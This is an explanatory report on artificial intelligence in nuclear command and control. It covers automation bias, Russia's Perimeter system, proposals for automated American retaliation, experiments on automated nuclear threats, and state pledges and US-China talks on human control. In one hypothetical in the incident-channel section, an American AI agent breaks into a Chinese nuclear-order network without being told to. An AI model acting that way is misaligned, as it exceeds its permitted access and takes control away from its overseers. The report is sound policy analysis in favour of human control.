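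The suspicion of tampering can be harmful too. If officers know that someone may have altered the data, they might ignore a real warning or be unable to decide what to believe. In a tabletop exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, players had more confidence in advice from people than from machines. This differs from the experiments on automation bias and suggests that designers have to guard against too little trust as well as too much. Letting officers see the original sensor data would help with both.

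### A malfunction that looks like an attack

An AI system outside NC3 could also frighten a rival by malfunctioning. If an American underwater drone lost contact with its operators during a crisis over Taiwan and started following a Chinese missile submarine, Chinese commanders might conclude that the United States had begun hunting their submarines. Washington could say that the drone had malfunctioned, but it would say the same if the hunt were real. If the drone used machine learning, engineers might also need days to work out why it had followed the submarine, which would make the denial less convincing.

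A similar accident has happened without AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time. If the accident had happened during their conflict in May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had much more reason to treat it as an attack.

Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" based on the Cold War agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters at sea. States would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning, without having to reveal their algorithms. In the drone example, a prior understanding about how drones behave when they lose contact, plus a quick call to Beijing, might keep Chinese commanders' *p* from rising much.

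### What China, Russia and the United States fear

Each country worries most about the forces it relies on to retaliate.

| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear about AI | Better American surveillance of mobile missile launchers | The same, plus attacks on warning radars and bombers | Better submarine detection, and losing the lead in AI to China |
| Evidence | Scholars at Tsinghua University and other Chinese experts | A Chinese account of Russian worries; damage from Ukrainian drones | A 2024 report from a US nuclear weapons laboratory; official statements about competition |
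| Response, or proposed response | New silos and more warning sensors; possibly launch on warning | Broader conditions for nuclear use in its 2024 doctrine | The laboratory report proposes missiles on trucks |

Su and colleagues' findings are not equally well supported. The Chinese views come mostly from scholars, who do not speak for the government, and China had reasons to build silos before anyone worried about AI. The evidence on Russia is the weakest, since the fear about mobile launchers comes from a Chinese paper. Russia does have a concrete example of the danger, however. In 2024 and 2025, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but losing a warning radar could still make Russian officers less certain whether the United States was attacking.

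The American report proposes mobile missiles for the United States because submarines may become easier to detect. Chinese experts, however, think mobile missiles are becoming vulnerable and fear that AI will find them. Both could be right about where the technology is heading, but each side may be overestimating what the other can already do.

### Why retaliation would probably survive

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made the sceptics' case in detail on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They argued that AI is unlikely to remove a major power's ability to retaliate, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of that power's submarines, mobile launchers and silos at about the same time.

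Submarines are hard to detect because radar barely penetrates seawater and sound travels through an ocean full of other noise. Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would need a vast number of sensors to watch the whole ocean, including some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender can also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

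Many countermeasures on land are cheap. A state can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones at night and under cloud, all without matching its rival's AI. Missile defence is also cheap to counter, since decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

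The attacker also cannot rehearse. It could test its software on a few submarines, but not on a whole fleet in wartime. If it tested malware on a rival's real NC3, the rival might think an attack had begun. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that was "100%" certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. In the submarine example, a leader who was told 95% but suspected the true figure was closer to 80% would face a threshold of 81% instead of 42%.

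Cold War history partly supports the sceptics. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet force at once. The Soviet Union later made its submarines quieter.

These arguments depend on the defender having time to adapt. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make retaliation less certain, and Lalwani agreed that very rapid AI progress could change the situation. Netting takes days to install, but the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). AI progress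 during those 11 years could expose weaknesses that the submarine's designers did not consider.

The sceptics are also more convincing about some countries than others. The United States has a large submarine fleet with direct access to two oceans. DW notes that Chinese missile submarines have had to operate mainly from shallow waters near Hainan, where sensors can find them more easily. North Korea and Pakistan have smaller forces and more reason to fear a disarming strike. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, and suggests that vulnerable states may be more tempted to automate. That could make a weak state with crude AI more dangerous in a crisis than a strong state with advanced AI.

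### Arms-race effects

If countermeasures work, deterrence survives, but states may spend heavily and build more weapons to maintain it. Pakistan has developed missiles that carry several warheads, partly in response to India's missile defences. Su and colleagues report that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and attribute much of this to emerging technologies such as AI. That may overstate AI's role, since many of the weapons are old and due for replacement anyway.

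A common argument for racing is that each side does better by building a new capability, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. If neither side races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore races and gets 2 points instead of 3.

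Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the argument is wrong because it underestimates the risks to the winner. They warn, for example, that a state might start a war to prevent a rival from developing AGI if it believed the rival would then dominate it. This would be another reason to strike first, even without any AI in NC3. Their reasoning also applies to AI used to find submarines. If an American system led China to adopt a launch-on-warning policy, the United States would face a greater risk of a mistaken Chinese launch, even if the system never found a submarine.

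A state that feels exposed can respond in ways that are more or less dangerous for its rivals. Quieter submarines, decoys and sturdier communications raise a rival's F without forcing anyone to decide faster. Putting more warheads on each missile may make the missile a more tempting target, because an attacker can destroy several warheads with one. Kent and colleagues found in 1988 that cutting the number of weapons alone could make a first strike more attractive, and recommended combining any cuts with better basing. Similarly, a government worried about AI surveillance today would do better to make its existing missiles harder to find before it pays for more.

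## Would automated retaliation strengthen deterrence?

Automated retaliation would probably add little to American deterrence, because the country's submarines already make retaliation very likely, and it would create a new way to start a nuclear war by mistake. A state that fears a first strike can hide its missiles or arrange for them to be launched after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built a system to do the latter, and two American strategists want the United States to build one that uses AI. They argue that an enemy is less likely to attack a country that is certain to hit back. Automation might be more useful to a government that wants to threaten others during a conventional war.

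### How Perimeter works

A decapitating strike kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Soviet planners prepared for one with backup command posts, radio links and rules for using them, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand" or Perimeter. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that Perimeter is really just one of the communication links. Together with an older book chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, his account gives this sequence:

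1. When sensors detect an attack, or earlier in a severe crisis, the leader issues a "preliminary command". This connects the network so that it can carry a launch order. The leader probably also authorises the backup command posts to retaliate on their own if necessary.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. Equipment checks whether the command posts have lost contact with the leader.
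4. If both conditions hold, officers in a surviving command post can send the launch order with their own codes.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile bases. Missiles in surviving silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system, said that it used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. According to a magazine account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the General Staff could still communicate and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would operate as if someone were alive to give the order.

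So people made two of the decisions. A leader had to enable the system, and officers in a bunker had to send the order. The designers had originally wanted to remove the second decision by having the command rockets launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order in time. The Soviet authorities rejected this plan because they might have been unable to stop the process, and they apparently never deployed that version.

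Perimeter could make a crisis safer in one respect. Soviet leaders who trusted it did not have to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. Perimeter could provide this benefit without the Americans knowing about it, but it could work as a threat only if they knew, and the Soviet Union kept it top secret for years.

### What Russia has today

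The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) states that Perimeter's capabilities are unknown and mentions unconfirmed reports that its central software uses AI.

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch and two partners published an investigation of Object 1335, a command post under a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch analysed more than two million documents. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, the army bought over 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site between 2018 and 2024, and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Many news reports concluded that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand.

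Podvig disagrees, because Russia had never switched it off. He thinks the work probably expanded the site's capabilities but sees no sign that it changed the site's purpose. Esina (2026) reported in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence lecturer, had suggested Russia was protecting the bunker after the United States used bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Stronger walls and more cable would fit that explanation.

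A retired general who worked on the upgrade wrote that the system can now operate "both in automated and in automatic mode". In automatic mode, nobody in the bunker would have to approve the launch. Podvig says this option already existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not use it. He also doubts that it matters much, because if an officer's instructions are to turn a key when a red light comes on, connecting the light directly to the lock changes little. He worries more about automation at the start of the process, when software assesses the warning and a leader decides whether to issue the preliminary command.

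But officers do not always act on the signals they receive. Yarynich described how the missile forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness. The others recognised the error, whereas an electronic circuit would have carried out the command. RAND has listed a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three ways an accidental nuclear war could begin, alongside a false early warning and a conventional war near Russia that escalates.

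### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an automated system of its own. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order.
2. New Russian and Chinese weapons reduce the time for this. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect at all.
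3. A president may therefore have too little time to decide.
4. The alternatives have serious drawbacks. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, but it would have to accept many deaths first. It could strike when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or station missiles near its rivals so that they had equally little time.
5. An AI system could detect the attack and carry out a response that the president had chosen in advance.

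The two strategists do not insist on this solution, and say they mainly want the United States to deal with the shrinking decision time somehow. They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would find the scenario closest to the actual attack and authorise the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch. At each step that used AI, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree, and a human would step in if they did not.

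The manual mode is easier to defend. Presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, and choosing in peacetime would give them time to think. The automatic mode would act on less evidence than Perimeter, which requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The American version would respond as soon as it detected incoming weapons, so a false alarm would be enough to trigger it.

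The second premise also weakens the fifth. AI can shorten the time between detection and response, but it can't respond to a stealthy missile that no sensor has picked up.

### Submarines, delegation and a false trigger

In an attack, a president has only minutes to launch silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, but submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later. Lowther and McGiffin accept that a stronger second strike could deter an attack, but they prefer not to rely on it, partly because the attack might kill the leadership and damage NC3. The objection is fair, but it supports more resilient communications and a plan for who takes over, neither of which requires a machine to make the decision to retaliate.

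Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. An officer who inherits the decision can wait for explosions, call other bases and ask whether the evidence makes sense. Delegation is also risky because the officer might launch without good reason. But a second officer who must also agree can catch that mistake, and neither has to decide within six minutes.

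Participants in ChinaTalk's discussion thought Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. One possible reason is that Russia depends more on land-based missiles, which Ryabikhin calls the main part of its deterrent.

To see how good an automatic system would have to be, suppose a crisis lasts 30 days and automation halves the chance of a nuclear attack. It makes nuclear war less likely overall only if it prevents more attacks than it causes by mistake. The figures here are illustrative:

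| Chance of attack without automation | Chance of a false launch per day | Chance of attack with automation | Chance of a false launch in 30 days | Total risk with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.35% |

Automation slightly reduces the risk in the first row but more than triples it in the second. The third row represents a country whose submarines already make an attack very unlikely. Automation can prevent few attacks in that case, so even a fairly reliable system increases the risk.

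Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce false launches only if they failed for different reasons, as independent sensors do. Algorithms that received the data from the simulated attack of November 1979 could all have agreed that it was real. AI Frontiers adds that developers have found it very hard to make AI resist deliberately manipulated data.

Someone would also have to judge when a crisis was bad enough to switch the system on. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials gave it selective data that confirmed their fears, and that this bias contributed to the 1983 war scare, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

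### Why a more credible threat can be more dangerous

A government might also threaten to use nuclear weapons first, not just in retaliation for a nuclear attack, for example to keep other countries out of a war. Such a threat is harder to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not make India accept the troops Pakistan sent into Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999.

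Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could commit a state to retaliating in the same way. A leader might lose their nerve, but a computer would not factor in the consequences unless someone had programmed it to.

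A simple formula shows what happens to the risk:

**Chance of nuclear use = chance that the target defies the threat × chance that the threat is carried out**

If a target defied a human leader's threat 80% of the time, and the leader followed through on 5% of those occasions, the chance of nuclear use would be 4%. Automating the threat might reduce defiance to 50% but raise follow-through to 95%, which would increase the chance of nuclear use to about 48%. It would fall back to 4% only if the target gave in about 96% of the time. This calculation leaves out accidental launches, which can happen even if the target obeys.

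Automated retaliation may look attractive to the leader who makes the threat, because they get what they want more often. But it also increases the risk of nuclear war for every country, including the leader's own.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European NATO countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia.

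In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's warning sensors detected the NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants in both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

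| Survey | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference | Higher with automation |
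| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. That survey's text stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later surveys, which made them a harder test. The members of parliament read both versions in random order because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

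The parliamentary result is odd because automation made members less willing to fight, even though they did not think it made a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or that backing down may have been easier to justify to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation.

The explicitness of the threat also mattered. Participants in the first survey began with a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that 35% of them then thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, the share was 56%. A leader could gain some of this credibility by making a clear threat, without giving a machine any control.

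### Would the threat work in a real crisis?

The surveys gave participants confirmation that the system was on, which a real government would probably lack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article from August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that verification would be extremely hard. No state would share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. States would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim could bring the benefits without the risk of an accidental launch. For example, journalists obtained a vast number of documents about the Object 1335 site, but outsiders still can't tell which mode Russia would use in a war.

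An automated threat can deter an adversary that isn't certain the system is on. In the earlier example, if NATO thought there was a 30% chance that the automatic system was on, it would put the chance of Russia following through at about 32%, well above the 5% for a human leader. Intelligence reports or a public test could raise NATO's estimate, and a record of bluffing would lower it.

Leaders would also have to want such a system, and most like to keep control of important decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader would be most tempted if they were losing a war, feared decapitation or did not trust the military. Even then, an off switch would remove much of the threat's extra credibility, because an opponent could expect the leader to use it at the last moment, but without one nobody could stop a false launch. The American proposal has the same credibility problem, because a president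 who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back.

It is also uncertain how well survey answers predict decisions in a crisis. The participants were not in danger, had no advisers and knew that the invasion was fictional. Members of parliament are closer to power than the public, but a prime minister would decide with a small group of ministers and officers. Public opinion could still influence that group. *Atomic Responsiveness*, an experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British officials, found that strong public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Giving in to a threat is a different decision, though, so the finding only partly supports the idea that a frightened public would make leaders back down.

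In July 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev told Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump then ordered nuclear submarines to deploy, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*. This was a much weaker threat than the one in the surveys, because Medvedev neither said that Russia had automated anything nor set a clear condition. But it led to a counter-threat, an outcome that the survey questions did not cover.

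Britain has promised to help defend Estonia, a NATO ally, which should have made Britons reluctant to give in. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported crossing Putin's line. The automated threat shifted opinion modestly, but a similar shift among several allied governments could delay a joint decision to defend a member. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO practise its response in war games. An automated system would react only to certain actions, so planners could look for ways to help Estonia without triggering it. They would need to explain this to the public, because in the first survey explicit nuclear threats reduced support even for military action that stayed within Putin's limits.

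## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions: the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan. None of these promises is a treaty, and they differ widely in scope. China has agreed only that people will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other four have endorsed a broader commitment that also covers the work of informing that decision and carrying it out. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable public promise about AI.

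### The promises and their legal force

The wider promise dates from July 2022, when France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about using nuclear weapons. A working paper records only the position of the states that submit it. The conference ended without an agreed outcome because Russia rejected the final draft.

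In the US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration made a similar promise about the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It said a human would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" of this kind. A posture review states one administration's policy, and the next administration can drop it without anyone else's approval. The Trump administration's position has to be inferred from officers' statements. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would keep a human in the loop. General Gebara's assurance that the president will always make the decision is much narrower than the 2022 promise.

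Congress put part of the idea into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checking messages from commanders and requiring "positive human actions" when carrying out the president's decision. A new president can't simply discard this provision, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it does not mention early warning. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act of 2023, which would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

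The 2022 formula appears almost word for word in the *Blueprint for Action*, a voluntary document that about 60 states endorsed at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among them. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. At the next REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also declined to join the final declaration.

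China agreed to a shorter statement in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, and they signed no joint document. Journalists have sometimes described the commitment as much broader than it was. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for instance, describes an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which neither leader promised.

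| Commitment | Nuclear-armed states | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Critical actions before and after the decision | Joint policy statement |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | The same, for decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Policy of one administration |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Parallel accounts of a meeting |
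| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | France, Britain, Pakistan, United States | Critical actions before and after the decision | Voluntary declaration |
| Defence authorisation act for 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |

Britain also made its own promise, in its 2022 defence AI strategy, to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. The word "political" rules out leaving the decision to an officer as well as to a machine. But the promise sets no limit on how much of the information reaching the prime minister may come from AI.

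The remaining four states have rules about who commands their weapons, but these are not rules about AI. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine gives the decision to the president. India's 2003 doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise retaliation. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise to control them in a particular way.

North Korea is the most worrying case. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command but also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may only mean that officers have standing orders to launch, but the law doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would launch the strike.

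### Testing the two wordings

In a hypothetical system, software combines the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and shows this on the president's screen with three possible responses. The president picks one, and the software then chooses a route for the order, checks the codes and launches the missiles. This system complies with the Biden–Xi wording because the president, though the only person involved, made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still break the American formula at several points.

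| NC3 function | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "All actions critical to informing and executing decisions" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Not included | Included if leaders would rely on the result |
| Attack assessment | Not included | Included |
| Summaries and options for the president | Not included | Included if critical |
| The president's decision | Included | Included, since the wording assumes that the president decides |
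| Routing and verifying the order | Not included | Included |
| Launch by the crews | Doubtful, because the decision has already been made | Included |
| Order to stop | Doubtful | Included in the US version |
| Maintenance and logistics | Not included | Probably not included |

The second column looks much safer, but that depends heavily on what "critical" means, and no government has publicly defined it. Warning software already raises alerts without human approval, which a strict reading of the American formula might forbid. A more sensible reading is that officers must assess the alert before it reaches the president, which is how the system is supposed to work now.

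General Neuman's proposal to let AI route launch orders is a harder case, because choosing the route is surely critical to executing the decision. The software would lose most of its advantage if a person had to approve each choice, but without that approval the Pentagon would have to explain why its promise didn't apply. It could reasonably answer that staff had approved the routing rules in advance and that the order also went out by other routes, but then having a human in the loop would mean that people approve the system's design, not each action it takes.

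A government could stretch the narrow wording in the same way to claim that a human would control the decision even if the proposed American "dead hand" were in automatic mode, because the president had chosen the response in advance and switched the system on. Most people would probably disagree, since nobody would have looked at the actual attack before the missiles left. The Biden–Xi sentence does not settle the question. A better sentence would require a person with launch authority to decide after the warning arrives.

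Even so, the narrow wording has the great advantage that China accepted it. The wider formula has many more supporters, but China has never been one of them. If the worst outcome is a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, a short sentence that both countries support may be worth more than a thorough one that only one supports. That argument is weaker if the main danger comes from the warning or the briefing, which the narrow wording doesn't cover.

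### Why non-nuclear states objected

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other states to join. The first version contained the 2022 formula. The State Department published a revised version with its supporters in November that omitted the sentence on nuclear weapons.

The objections came from states without nuclear weapons. The sentence promised human control, but it also referred to "sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. A government that endorsed it could appear to accept that states have a right to make such decisions, as long as a person makes them. That is awkward for any state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons, and especially for parties to the treaty that bans them. These states would also have been endorsing a rule that they had no weapons to apply to.

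The dispute was about what the sentence implied, and better drafting partly resolved it. The REAIM text added that the promise was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, and many non-nuclear states endorsed the text. In late 2025 a large majority in the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on the risks of AI in NC3 that called for human control, but the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. By then, non-nuclear states were asking for more human control than some nuclear-armed states would accept at the request of outsiders.

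### The US–China talks of 2026

When a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 for the first formal talks on AI, the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and preferred to talk about export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries reached the agreement in Peru later that year, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

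American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's Commerce Ministry announced afterwards that the two sides had set up an AI dialogue under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a second exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

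The Chinese account of the meeting included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, this echoes the 2024 agreement. The statement covers all AI but does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is broader than the 2024 agreement and vaguer about what anyone has to do.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several different versions of this. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Both would cover a nuclear launch, but only the first would clearly cover a drone shooting down another drone. An attack assessment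 might count as a military decision, but it is hard to call it a major military action.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since it covers a person who starts an operation and then watches the software run it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether it would be enough for a commander to approve the whole operation, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike.

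No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version is more cautious. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. For now, it is safer to treat Bessent's remarks as an American description of a conversation than as a new Chinese commitment.

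It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but by early December neither government seemed to have published an account of it. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's deadline as referring to the Shenzhen summit, so both governments could say they met the deadline there. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

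The planned agenda suggests that NC3 was not a priority. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists three aims: agreeing on what counts as a major AI risk, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and placing AI governance in a broader framework. It does not mention nuclear command. The dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, and neither Bessent nor He is responsible for nuclear forces. This arrangement may have made the dialogue easier to set up, but someone who knows NC3 would have to join before it could deal with the wording problems above.

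### Would the incident channel help?

A channel for AI incidents could help in a nuclear crisis even if the dialogue never discussed launch decisions. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network that carried nuclear orders, though no one in Washington had told it to. Chinese officers might have minutes to judge whether an attack had begun. The United States could at least use the channel to tell them quickly that it was investigating.

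Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command.

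The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more specific proposals by Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang proposes a military hotline and a ban on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. These rules would fill a gap, because every commitment since 2022 concerns a state's control of its own weapons and none stops it from releasing software in a rival's network. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

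A hotline is useful only if someone answers, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after the United States spotted a Chinese balloon over its territory in February 2023. She expects Chinese officers to stay silent until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which could take days. An automated cyber exchange could be over in seconds. The two governments could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on a short message that duty officers may send without permission, such as "we did not order this and are investigating".

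### Whose definition of human control?

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the United States and China could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Their positions on conventional weapons show that the worry is realistic. The Pentagon's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American diplomats have long resisted "meaningful human control" as a standard. China supports human control but has proposed banning only autonomous weapons that have a long list of extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started, and few real weapons would match that description.

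A useful definition of human control in nuclear command would have to specify who must approve and at which step, whether they can see the sensor data or only the software's conclusion, whether they can refuse, and what happens if they do nothing. The software might wait for approval, or it might go ahead unless somebody stops it, as Soviet designers once wanted their command rockets to do. A government could describe either system as being under human control.

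Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. That is the right direction, but more detail makes agreement harder because a state may not want to reveal how many people have to approve a launch, or what happens when one of them can't be reached. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that even a person with full authority to refuse may simply accept the software's recommendation.

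### Can anyone check?

Nobody can verify these promises the way inspectors used to verify limits on missiles. Missiles are large enough to count, but software is easy to hide and copy, and engineers can change it the day after an inspection. If a government invited observers to watch launch crews turn their keys, the observers would learn that a person can launch the missile, but not whether there is another way to launch it. To rule that out, they would need access to the whole system, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to grant.

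Outsiders get some evidence from contracts, budgets, exercises, defectors and leaks. The Pentagon's call for missile-tracking software was public, for instance, as was its plan to let some alerts trigger automated processes. But such evidence is much easier to find in the United States than in China or Russia. An arrangement that relied on it would expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, which is one reason for American officials to be wary of detailed promises.

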